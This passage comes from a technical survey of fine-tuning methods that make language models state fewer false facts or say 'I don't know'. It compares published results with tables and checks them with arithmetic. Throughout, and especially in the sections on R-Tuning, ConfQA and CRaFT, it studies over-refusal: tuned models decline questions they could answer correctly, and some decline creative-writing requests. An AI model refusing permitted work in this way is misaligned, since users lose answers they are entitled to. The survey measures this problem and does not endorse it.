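| Model | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
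|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before fine-tuning, with passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with passages | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Training on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the passages, which gave those biographies more facts that the model could not recall.

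The 2.2-point gap is small, but a related experiment produced a much larger one. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer biographies written with passages over those written from memory, the share of correct claims fell to 23.5%.

The FLAME method takes its factual training answers from the base model, which writes them after seeing five similar questions with human answers. It keeps the human answers for requests that don't depend on facts, such as writing a story. In biographies written by Llama-2 70B, 49.5% of claims were correct after this training, compared with 44.7% after training only on human answers.

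The method has done worse with small models. Becker and colleagues found no improvement with Qwen3 4B. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA was 53.9% with FLAME, compared with 64.1% with ordinary SFT. This is probably because a small model's own answers contain many errors, and FLAME trains on them without checking them.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares Wikipedia text with the model's own text as training data for three instruct models of about 7 billion parameters. Shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors, so every version of a training answer had the same number of claims. One method chose claims by checking them against Wikipedia. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal state after the claim.

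The table gives the share of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported:

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, claims chosen by the probe | 66.9% | 42.6% | the probe rejected every claim |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
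| Model's own text, claims chosen by the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The first two rows are the best-controlled test of the idea, because both use true claims and differ mainly in whether a probe of the model's internal state classifies them as true. Selecting claims with the probe helped in all eight comparisons of this kind, including those on plot summaries and medical terms. But the probe may favour generic claims, and a model that learns to write generic claims will make fewer mistakes regardless of what it knows.

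Training on random claims from the model's own text did better than training on Wikipedia in only six of nine comparisons. When the model's claims were first checked against Wikipedia, training on them did better in all nine, so it seems to matter both that the claims are familiar to the model and that they are true.

### Removing claims the model is unsure of

UNIT-cut, from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keeps the human answers and removes the claims to which the model gives low confidence. A helper model first splits each answer into claims. For each token x of a claim, the method takes the most likely tokens at that position and sorts them by whether they would keep the meaning, contradict it or do neither. The confidence for the token is then

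c(x) = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction))

and the uncertainty of the claim is 1 − ∏ c(x), with the product taken over its tokens.

Suppose a claim gives a year, and the model puts 30% probability on that year, 30% on other years and 40% on words that would continue the sentence differently. The confidence is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. The formula excludes the 40% because it reflects doubt about the wording, not the year.

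UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model rewrites the rest into fluent answers. Wu and colleagues tested it on LFRQA, a set of long human answers to questions in fields such as biomedicine and finance. Training on the edited answers instead of the originals raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 50.2% to 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49.6% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. UNIT-cut also improved the share of correct claims in all 32 comparisons across two tests, which varied the amount and mix of training data.

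The answers often became less informative. GPT-4o was told to rate how informative they were, regardless of whether they were true. Llama's score fell in all 16 comparisons and Qwen's in five of 16.

The cut-off removes a quarter of the claims regardless of how many facts the model has learned. Confidence is also only weakly related to whether a claim is true. Wu and colleagues tested how well their confidence measure separated true claims from false ones in the models' answers, and even with the best threshold its balanced accuracy was only 57–66%, where 50% is chance. This limits UNIT-ref, a variant that trains the model on the whole answer followed by a list of its doubtful claims. The resulting models were little better than chance at flagging their own false claims.

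### Testing what the model can recall

Becker and colleagues add two methods. One, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's answer, as FLAME does, and has the model expand it. The method then checks each claim against Wikipedia and builds the training answer only from supported claims.

Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and uses no outside evidence:

1. A helper model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims. It always keeps claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
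2. For each other claim, it writes five questions that make sense on their own.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The helper marks each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one.
6. The helper rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

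If eⱼ and dⱼ are the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question j, the rule in step 5 is

known ⇔ |{j : eⱼ ≥ 1}| ≥ 2 and |{j : dⱼ ≥ 1}| ≤ 2

One training answer states that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, Qwen3 4B answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. All five questions got contradicting answers and none got a supporting one, so the claim failed both conditions and the helper removed it, even though it is true.

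The wording of the questions can decide whether a borderline claim passes. Seven answers supported the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, and three contradicted it. Every question got at least one supporting answer, but the claim failed because three questions also got an answer with the wrong city, and the rule allows only two. The claim was included for its year, which the model got right in nine of the ten answers. A nearly identical claim passed because its questions mentioned that Kraków had been the capital before.

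For Qwen3 4B, Recall Rewrite removed 8,199 of the 39,853 claims it tested, or 21%. No answer had contradicted about a fifth of the removed claims. The method uses ten answers per claim, whereas Gekhman and colleagues used 170 per fact, so its "unknown" label is less reliable. It also turned 302 of the 3,467 training answers into refusals, including seven from which it had removed nothing. Preparing the data cost about $44.

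### Fewer false claims and many more refusals

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on each version of the data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. The models then wrote biographies of 500 people, and a language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of false claims in the table below can be calculated from the other columns.

| Training answers | People declined | Supported claims | False claims (approx.) | Share supported | FActScore |
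|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the false claims and about half of the supported ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the false claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it is the better choice when the model should keep answering.

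The FActScores in the last column overstate Recall Rewrite's improvement because they count each refusal as 100%. Each written biography is scored by the share of its claims that are supported, and the scores are averaged over all 500 people. Recall Rewrite's 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of its 76.4 points, and a model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. Among the biographies each model wrote, the average is about 52% for Recall Rewrite and 34% for standard SFT, a gain of about 19 points instead of 42. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score about 26, below standard SFT's 33.

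Even the rise in the share of correct claims, from 36.0% to 56.2%, comes partly from skipping people the model knew little about. On the 248 people both models wrote about, standard SFT got about 49% of its claims right and Recall Rewrite got 56%. So about 8 of the 20 points come from more accurate writing about the same people, and the other 12 come from skipping.

Recall Rewrite was mostly right to skip those people. Standard SFT wrote about 248 of the 252 people Recall Rewrite declined, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision.

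Refusals were less often justified on WildHalu, a test with 500 entities from fields such as computing, culture and geography. The share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. For eight of the 55 refused entities, at least 70% of the claims from the model trained with standard SFT were true. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which that model had made 21 claims, all correct.

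Much of Recall Rewrite's lead comes from the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of those refusals, the model declined to write about 66 people, and 43.9% of the claims in its biographies were supported. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher share, 45.1%, and produced far more supported claims (5,043 against 2,989).

OLMo 3 7B changed in the same direction but less sharply:

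| OLMo 3 7B on biographies | People declined | Supported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |
| Developer's instruct model | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The Allen Institute trained its instruct model on different data, then used preference training and reinforcement learning. That model did better than Recall Rewrite on biographies but worse on WildHalu, where it scored 78.5% against 82.7%. Alibaba's instruct version of Qwen3 4B declined to write biographies for 243 people but gave 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as Recall Rewrite. A model can therefore decline half the biographies without losing half its supported claims, though both developers used far more training than Becker and colleagues did.

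### Changing only the share of known claims

The methods above differ in more than which claims they keep, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on Qwen3 4B. They kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims among the claims that need stored knowledge.

| Known claims in training answers | People declined | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
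|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The training data included the same 302 refusals each time, but the model declined to answer about 214 people in one case and 4 in another. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to decline from refusals only when the other training answers stay within its knowledge. If the data also contain confident answers full of facts the model doesn't know, its not knowing something no longer predicts that the training answer will be a refusal.

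Accuracy barely changed when the share of known claims rose from none to half, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. A weakness of the test is that the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims when all were known and 12.6 when all were unknown. The test also covers only one model and one dataset.

### Questions that have no answer

UnknownBench mixes ordinary questions with ones that nobody could answer, because they rest on a false premise or mention something that doesn't exist. Half the questions in each of its three sets are answerable. Becker and colleagues report the precision and recall of refusals, from which the share of answerable questions declined follows:

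| Question set | Unanswerable declined, standard SFT → Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined, standard SFT → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Ordinary questions with an invented noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite has the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on all three sets. But it roughly doubles refusals of answerable questions, and its overall accuracy on false premises is lower than standard SFT's (70.8% against 72.6%).

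Some of the unnecessary refusals probably come from mistakes in the training data, where the helper model had replaced answers to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" with refusals. The fine-tuned model later declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing or opinions.

### Changing the loss instead of the answers

Two further methods leave the training answers as they are and change how the model learns from them. Huang and colleagues' SEAL adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When the model prefers another token to the correct one, SEAL moves part of the target probability to the rejection token:

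α = 0.5 × (1 − p_correct / p_max)

Suppose a model trained with SEAL assigns a probability of 10% to the correct token and 40% to its top-ranked token. The share of the training target given to the rejection token, α, is then 0.375, and the correct token gets the remaining 62.5%. A second term in the loss penalises rejection where the model would have been right. When the model answers questions, SEAL compares several candidate answers and ranks those with a low rejection probability higher.

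Llama-3-8B's accuracy on PopQA rose from 32.3% under ordinary SFT to 36.3% with the new loss alone, and to 39.0% with the comparison of candidates. Its FActScore on biographies rose from 25.0 to 29.8, still below the base model's 33.1.

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) uses a separate process to label each sentence of a training answer by its risk of being unsupported. For factual tokens in risky sentences, it adds a loss term, −log(1 − p), that lowers the token's probability p. The term applies only if the token is already the model's most probable one and would remain so after the intended reduction. This lowers the model's confidence in the risky fact without teaching it a different one.

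The average score on three factual tests rose modestly, from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain for Qwen3 4B could be due to chance, since that model scored slightly below ordinary SFT with two of the four weights that Xu and colleagues tried for the extra term. The models also had five retrieved passages for each PopQA and TriviaQA question, so these results provide little evidence about recall from memory.

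Xu and colleagues also tested NOVA, a filter from *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025). NOVA keeps or drops whole training examples based on how well their answers match what the model itself tends to say. It raised the average factual score of both Qwen models but lowered Llama's from 71.5 to 67.2.

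## What does training a model to say "I don't know" achieve?

Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it cannot answer. A small model tuned this way gives far fewer false answers. It usually gives fewer correct answers too, and how many fewer depends mainly on how many questions it declines.

### The R-Tuning recipe

The method comes from *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023):

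1. Put each training question to the model once.
2. Compare the model's answer with the reference answer.
3. If they match, keep the reference answer as the target. If they don't, replace it with "I don't know" or a similar phrase.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the pairs with the usual loss.

A lucky guess in the first step counts as knowledge, so some of the targets are mistaken from the start.

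Later researchers often mean this version when they write about R-Tuning, but Zhang and colleagues treated it as a variant. Their main version keeps the reference answer for every question and adds a follow-up question about whether the model is sure, with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" as the target. It therefore still trains the model on facts it doesn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful.

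Zhang and colleagues tested the replacement version on ParaRel, a set of simple questions such as which country a person is a citizen of. They trained on about half of the kinds of facts in the set and tested on both halves. They report accuracy only for the questions the tuned model answered, but they also give its coverage, so the shares of all questions follow. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, an early Llama model:

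| Test questions | Training | Coverage | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | None | 100% | 37.8% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| | Reference answers only | 100% | 63.7% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| | With "I don't know" | 44.1% | 37.9% | 6.2% | 14.1% |
| Other kinds | None | 100% | 34.4% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Reference answers only | 100% | 43.4% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
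| | With "I don't know" | 28.1% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 30.5% |

On the kinds of questions it was trained on, the model tuned to say "I don't know" gave as many correct answers as the untuned model and a tenth as many wrong ones. But ordinary SFT on the same questions would have made it 26 points more accurate. On other kinds of questions, the tuned model lost more than 40% of the untuned model's correct answers.

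The model learned which questions to decline. On familiar kinds of questions, the untrained model was right on 38% of all questions, but on 72% of those that the tuned model answered. The tuned model got 86% of that same subset right, so most of the improvement came from selecting which questions to answer, and the rest from answering them more accurately.

The same training method achieved little where the model knew almost nothing. Before fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 21% on multiple-choice exam questions of the kinds used in its training, below the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning, it declined to answer 94% of the questions and got 22% of the rest right.

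Zhang and colleagues also tried questions that have no answer, for example because they mention an invented animal. The tuned models declined at least 98% of them. However, these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### Labels or the model's own confidence

Standard R-Tuning chooses the unsure questions by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing them without this comparison. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. In eight of twelve tests, the resulting models were better than standard R-Tuning models at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones. This method still used reference answers in the training targets.

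Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, took reference answers out of the training altogether. Working at the company Transformer Lab, they used three Llama and three Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They drew 700 questions for development and 700 for testing from PopQA and TriviaQA, with no person, place or work appearing in both sets. Before training, each model answered every question greedily. Its confidence in an answer with tokens t₁ to tₘ was the average log-probability of those tokens:

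s(q) = (1/m) Σᵢ log p_θ(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, s is about −0.51, the same as if both tokens had a probability of 0.6. By this measure, a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 73–86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

Asaria and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with LoRA in four ways:

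- **Plain SFT** used the model's own answer as the target for every question.
- **Label-based abstention** used the model's own answer where it was right and "I'm not sure" where it was wrong.
- **Confidence-based abstention** used "I'm not sure" for the questions with the lowest confidence and the model's own answer for the rest, whether right or wrong.
- **Extra weight** kept an answer as the target for every question but made the low-confidence questions count for more in the loss.

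Another language model, Gemma 2 27B, graded the test answers. The table gives the hallucination rates, with coverage for the confidence-based method in the last column:

| Model | Untrained | Plain SFT | Label-based | Confidence-based | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 74.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 55.3% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
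| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

Plain SFT changed little, as expected when the targets are answers the model already gives. In a smaller test with 250 questions, weighting low-confidence questions more heavily didn't reduce the hallucination rate either. The improvement therefore came from teaching the models to decline, not from more practice on difficult questions.

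The two abstention methods did about equally well, and their confidence intervals overlapped for all six models. The overlap is weaker evidence of similar performance for the Qwen models because they answered so few questions. At 9% coverage, Qwen3 4B answered only about 63 of the 700, so even a ten-point gap could be due to chance. Asaria and colleagues also trained each model only once per method.

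The confidence-based method still relied indirectly on labels, because Asaria and colleagues set its threshold so that its coverage would roughly match that of the label-based model. Someone without labels can rank questions by confidence but has no obvious way to decide how many the model should decline.

*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares R-Tuning with training on the predictions of a probe of the model's internal state, using two such probes on Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B with four question sets. On a 100-point score that combines good answers and good refusals, the probe-based model was within three points of R-Tuning in 14 of 16 comparisons. But the probe was trained on 10,000 labelled questions, so this method still needs labels, though fewer.

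### How many correct answers are lost

The hallucination rates in the table leave out every question the model declined. The share of all questions answered correctly is

accuracy = coverage × (1 − hallucination rate)

After confidence-based training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across all questions is 0.38 × (1 − 0.164), or about 32%. Asaria and colleagues don't report how many questions the untrained model declined. Its accuracy was 55.5% if it answered all of them. If it declined some, its accuracy was lower, and training reduced accuracy by less than the figures below suggest.

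| Share of all questions | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen3 4B, before | Qwen3 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.5% | 31.8% | 34.0% | 7.3% |
| Wrong | 44.5% | 6.2% | 66.0% | 1.7% |
| Declined | 0% (assumed) | 62% | 0% (assumed) | 91% |

Llama lost up to 43% of its correct answers and Qwen up to 78%. On the same assumption, the other four models lost between 43% and 76%.

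Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, training raises Llama's score when k is above about 0.6 and Qwen's when k is above about 0.4. With a penalty of one point, Qwen's score rises from −0.32 to +0.06. A model that declined every question would score 0, so most of that gain is possible without any ability to pick which questions to decline.

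For each correct answer lost, the training avoided about 1.6 wrong answers for Llama and 2.4 for Qwen. Qwen's number is higher because it started with more wrong answers. Declining questions at random would avoid 0.8 wrong answers per correct answer lost for Llama and 1.9 for Qwen.

Asaria and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 7 to 1 but don't say at what coverage. It cannot be that high for these two models at the coverage in the table. Llama declined 62% of the questions, and it would have got 44.5% of all the questions wrong. Even if it declined every one of those, the other 17.5% would have been questions it could answer, so its ratio could be at most about 2.5 to 1. The maximum for Qwen is about 2.6 to 1.

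The 7-to-1 figure probably comes from a setting where the models decline to answer much less often. Asaria and colleagues also write that 39% of all questions still got a wrong answer after confidence-based training, whereas at the coverage in the table the share is 7% or lower for every model. The model was highly confident in most of those remaining wrong answers. The method cannot catch such errors and even trains the model to repeat them, because a confident wrong answer becomes a training target.

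### A prompt that asks for confidence

Meta's version of the recipe, ConfQA, adds an instruction to answer only if confident. In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the training data from 3,000 simple questions, split equally among popular, less popular and obscure entities in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. When the model answered correctly, the training target was the reference answer, and otherwise it was "I am unsure about the answer". The researchers included the instruction in the training input and tested the model with and without it.

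Huang, Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as their main model, which is much larger than the others in this section. They report that ConfQA cut its hallucination rate from 20–40% to below 5%, although the rate on DBpedia was 5.2%. This rate is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Accuracy also fell on all four of their short-answer tests, including from 52.0% to 31.5% on DBpedia and from 20.0% to 4.9% on SimpleQA.

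They repeated the training with two small models. The table gives accuracy and, after the slash, the wrong-answer rate on DBpedia questions:

| Model | Untrained, no instruction | Untrained, with instruction | ConfQA, no instruction | ConfQA, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% / 26.0% | 47.0% / 26.2% | 49.0% / 17.5% | 31.5% / 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.3% / 52.8% | 12.0% / 23.5% | 21.5% / 27.7% | 8.3% / 3.0% |
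| Gemma 3 4B | 19.5% / 76.0% | 20.5% / 75.2% | 22.3% / 38.8% | 6.0% / 1.8% |

Without the instruction at test time, the trained small models gave about half as many wrong answers as before and no fewer correct ones. Adding the instruction removed most of the remaining wrong answers, but also 61% of Qwen's correct ones and 73% of Gemma's. For Qwen, going from the third column to the fourth avoided about 1.9 wrong answers for each correct one lost, much like the ratios in Asaria and colleagues' experiment. The first refusals seem to remove few correct answers because they fall on questions the model would almost certainly get wrong. As the model declines more questions, it also declines more that it would have answered correctly.

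On other kinds of questions, these refusals sometimes replaced more correct answers. Without the instruction, Qwen kept nearly all its correct answers on a set of film questions and on CRAG, a set of simple and complex questions from five fields. Gemma's accuracy on CRAG fell from 26.8% to 19.3%, while its wrong-answer rate fell from 70.2% to 41.4%.

The instruction needs to be present during training to have its full effect. When Huang, Xu and colleagues left it out of the 70-billion-parameter model's training and added it only at test time, the wrong-answer rate on DBpedia was 13.8% instead of 5.2%. The instruction hardly affected the untrained versions of that model and Gemma. It made the untrained Qwen model more cautious and cut its wrong answers about as much as training did, but Qwen lost nearly half its correct answers, more than it lost with training.

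Huang, Xu and colleagues also trained the 70-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 questions without any refusals, using the reference answer as the target every time. This mostly taught the model to stop declining. Tested without the instruction, it declined only 1.5% of DBpedia questions, compared with 22.0% before training. Its wrong-answer rate rose from 26.0% to 49.8%, and its accuracy fell slightly, to 48.7%. On SimpleQA, its wrong-answer rate rose from 35.9% to 78.5%.

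SimpleQA also shows that a low wrong-answer rate can be misleading. With ConfQA and the instruction, Gemma's wrong-answer rate fell from 94.2% to 2.5%, mainly because it answered only 2.7% of the questions. Of the answers it still gave, 93% were wrong, compared with 96% before training. Qwen's hallucination rate also barely moved, from 95% to 94%. Both models learned to decline hard questions in general but got little better at picking out the few they could answer.

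Declining a question does less harm if the system then searches for the answer. In the full ConfRAG system, when the model says "I am unsure", the system waits for an answer based on retrieved text. If the model declines a question it knows, the response takes longer, but the system may still answer correctly. On CRAG, the 70-billion-parameter model reached 62.3% accuracy this way, compared with 61.1% when the system used retrieval for every question, and the median response time fell from 1.9 to 1.3 seconds. On SimpleQA, where the model declined almost every question, accuracy was also about the same as with retrieval for every question, but the system saved little time.

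### Refusals about American rivers

Ackermann and Emanuilov had a less encouraging result with Gemma 3 4B. They trained one copy on facts about rivers in the United States and a second with "I don't know" in place of the answers the model had got wrong. The second copy's refusals had a precision of 56.7% and a recall of 63.7%, meaning that 43.3% of its refusals were unnecessary and it answered more than a third of the questions it should have declined.

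Ackermann and Emanuilov call this precision barely better than chance, apparently taking chance to be 50%. But a model that declines at random has a precision equal to the share of questions it should decline, so if it should decline 80%, its precision is 80%. By the calculation above, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals in Asaria and colleagues' experiment had a precision of about 62%, not much higher than Gemma's, but random refusals would have reached only 44.5%. Precision is also hard to interpret without coverage.

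It is unclear what precision Gemma would have achieved by refusing at random. The untrained model got about 83% of its test questions wrong. If those were the questions it should have declined, random refusals would have had a precision of about 83%, and the trained model's 56.7% would be much worse than chance. But the published figures are inconsistent with that. At a precision of 56.7% and a recall of 63.7%, the model refused 0.49 questions unnecessarily for every question it should have declined, which is possible only if it should have declined at most 67% of the total. Ackermann and Emanuilov must therefore have used a different standard for a proper refusal or a different mix of questions. Their written definition counts a refusal as proper if their river database doesn't support the claim, regardless of what the model knows.

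Ackermann and Emanuilov trained the model on the whole dataset. If the standard did match the training targets, the low recall means that the model failed to reproduce more than a third of the refusals it had trained on. That would suggest that it had not learned its training data well, a problem that also seems to have affected the copy they trained on river facts. The experiment is weak evidence against refusal-aware tuning because they ran it only once and did not report coverage.

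## Why do trained models refuse what they know and answer what they don't?

Over-refusal and over-answering have largely the same cause. To either answer or refuse a new question, the model can use only its internal state, which does not fully separate the answers it would get right from those it would get wrong.

### Similar questions with opposite targets

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. A static conflict arises when two questions look almost the same to the model but have opposite targets. As an illustration, suppose a model gives these answers before training:

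| Question | Model's answer | Target in training |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Corozal District? | Corozal Town (correct) | Corozal Town |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | Belmopan (wrong) | I don't know |

The questions differ in one name, and neither place is well known, so the model may represent them in nearly the same way. Suppose it cannot tell such questions apart at all, and a share q of them has "I don't know" as the target. If the model refuses with probability p, the part of its average loss that depends on refusing is

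−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. With q at 80%, the model learns to refuse with a probability of 80% on all of these questions. Under greedy decoding it then declines every one, including those it knew. With q at 20%, it tends to answer them all, including those it didn't know. The same conflict can therefore cause over-refusal or over-answering.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues looked for such pairs by comparing the questions' vectors in the last layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Many questions with "I don't know" as the target had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a question that kept its answer.

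### Labels that go out of date

A dynamic conflict arises because the labels are based on what the model knew before training, but its knowledge changes during training. The model may become able to answer a question it got wrong at the start, but the training target is still "I don't know".

Zhu, Ma and colleagues measured the shift by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions that it already answered reliably and then retesting it. They call this rehearsal training. The original model gave the correct option a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After rehearsal, that probability was higher on 3,571 of them, or 69%.

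This figure probably overstates the problem. It counts any rise, even one from 10% to 12%, which leaves the question unknown. Only 13% of the questions that started at 50% or above improved, so the model may have just spread its probability more evenly over the options. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, 12% of the initially weak questions improved after the same amount of rehearsal. Gekhman and colleagues' models likewise got very few Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning. Outdated labels therefore probably matter most for facts that the model partly knows.

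### CRaFT and its effect

The remedy that Zhu, Ma and colleagues propose, CRaFT, chooses the training examples more carefully:

1. Put each open question to the model ten times. Record how many answers are correct and how similar the answers are to each other, which serves as a measure of certainty.
2. Carry out rehearsal training and measure correctness again.
3. Keep the real answer as the target for questions above a correctness threshold.
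4. Drop the questions below the threshold that improved during rehearsal. The remaining ones are candidates for "I don't know".
5. Use only the most certain questions from the group with real answers and the least certain from the group of candidates.
6. Fine-tune the original model on the result, with four refusals for every real answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options replace the ten answers. Step 4 deals with the dynamic conflict. Step 5 deals with the static conflict by leaving a gap between the two groups.

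These results are for Llama 3 8B. The model learned from MMLU questions for the MMLU test and from TriviaQA questions for the other two. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 33.1% |
| | Ordinary refusal-aware tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 25.3% |
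| | CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 15.3% |
| TriviaQA | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% | 33.2% |
| | Ordinary refusal-aware tuning | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 22.5% |
| | CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| Natural Questions | None | 40.3% | 59.7% | 0% | 59.7% |
| | Ordinary refusal-aware tuning | 17.2% | 25.6% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
| | CRaFT | 19.0% | 27.5% | 53.5% | 59.1% |

CRaFT is meant to reduce over-refusal, but it led to more refusals and fewer correct answers than ordinary refusal-aware tuning in seven of eight comparisons, across two models and four tests. Its refusals were, however, better targeted at questions the model would have answered wrongly. On MMLU, the extra refusals removed 12.0 points of wrong answers and 10.6 points of correct ones, whereas random extra refusals would have removed about three correct answers for each wrong one. The improvement on TriviaQA was small, and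 on Natural Questions neither method's refusals were better targeted than chance.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues judge the models by a score that works out as

accuracy − k × wrong-answer rate

where k is the untrained model's ratio of correct to wrong answers. The untrained model scores 0, and so does one that refuses at random. For Llama 3 8B, k is about 2 on MMLU and TriviaQA, and CRaFT raises the score from 20.4 to 34.0 and from 18.8 to 21.5. With k at 1, the advantage almost disappears (42.3 against 43.7, and 32.2 against 32.6). Much of CRaFT's effect is therefore greater caution, which fits the finding in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test with passages, that abstention training moves models along the trade-off between answering and declining without improving it.

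It is also unclear which conflict matters more. On MMLU, dealing with either one alone raised the score. On TriviaQA, dealing with only the static conflict lowered Llama 3 8B's score to 12.8, while dealing with only the dynamic conflict raised it to 20.5.

### What later work found

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, tested CRaFT again in *GRAIT*, using LoRA instead of the full fine-tuning used in the earlier TriviaQA experiment. Llama 3 8B declined only 14.5% of TriviaQA questions and had a hallucination rate of 32.4%, barely below the untrained model's. CRaFT's benefit on open questions may therefore depend on the training method.

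They also examined how learning to refuse one question affects refusal of others. A training step on an "I don't know" example i changes the loss for refusing question j by roughly −η⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, where η is the learning rate and gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two refusal losses. Across MMLU examples, the average effect on unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with the average effect on known ones, so the examples that best teach a model to decline unknown questions also tend to push it hardest to decline known ones. They conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. Their method gives more weight to examples with a large gap between the two effects, and raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.7 points.

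The choice of known examples made a much bigger difference:

| Known examples in training | Correct on MMLU | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliably known | 50.4% | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| Random | 61.4% | 20.5% | 18.1% |
| Least reliably known | 64.0% | 25.3% | 10.7% |

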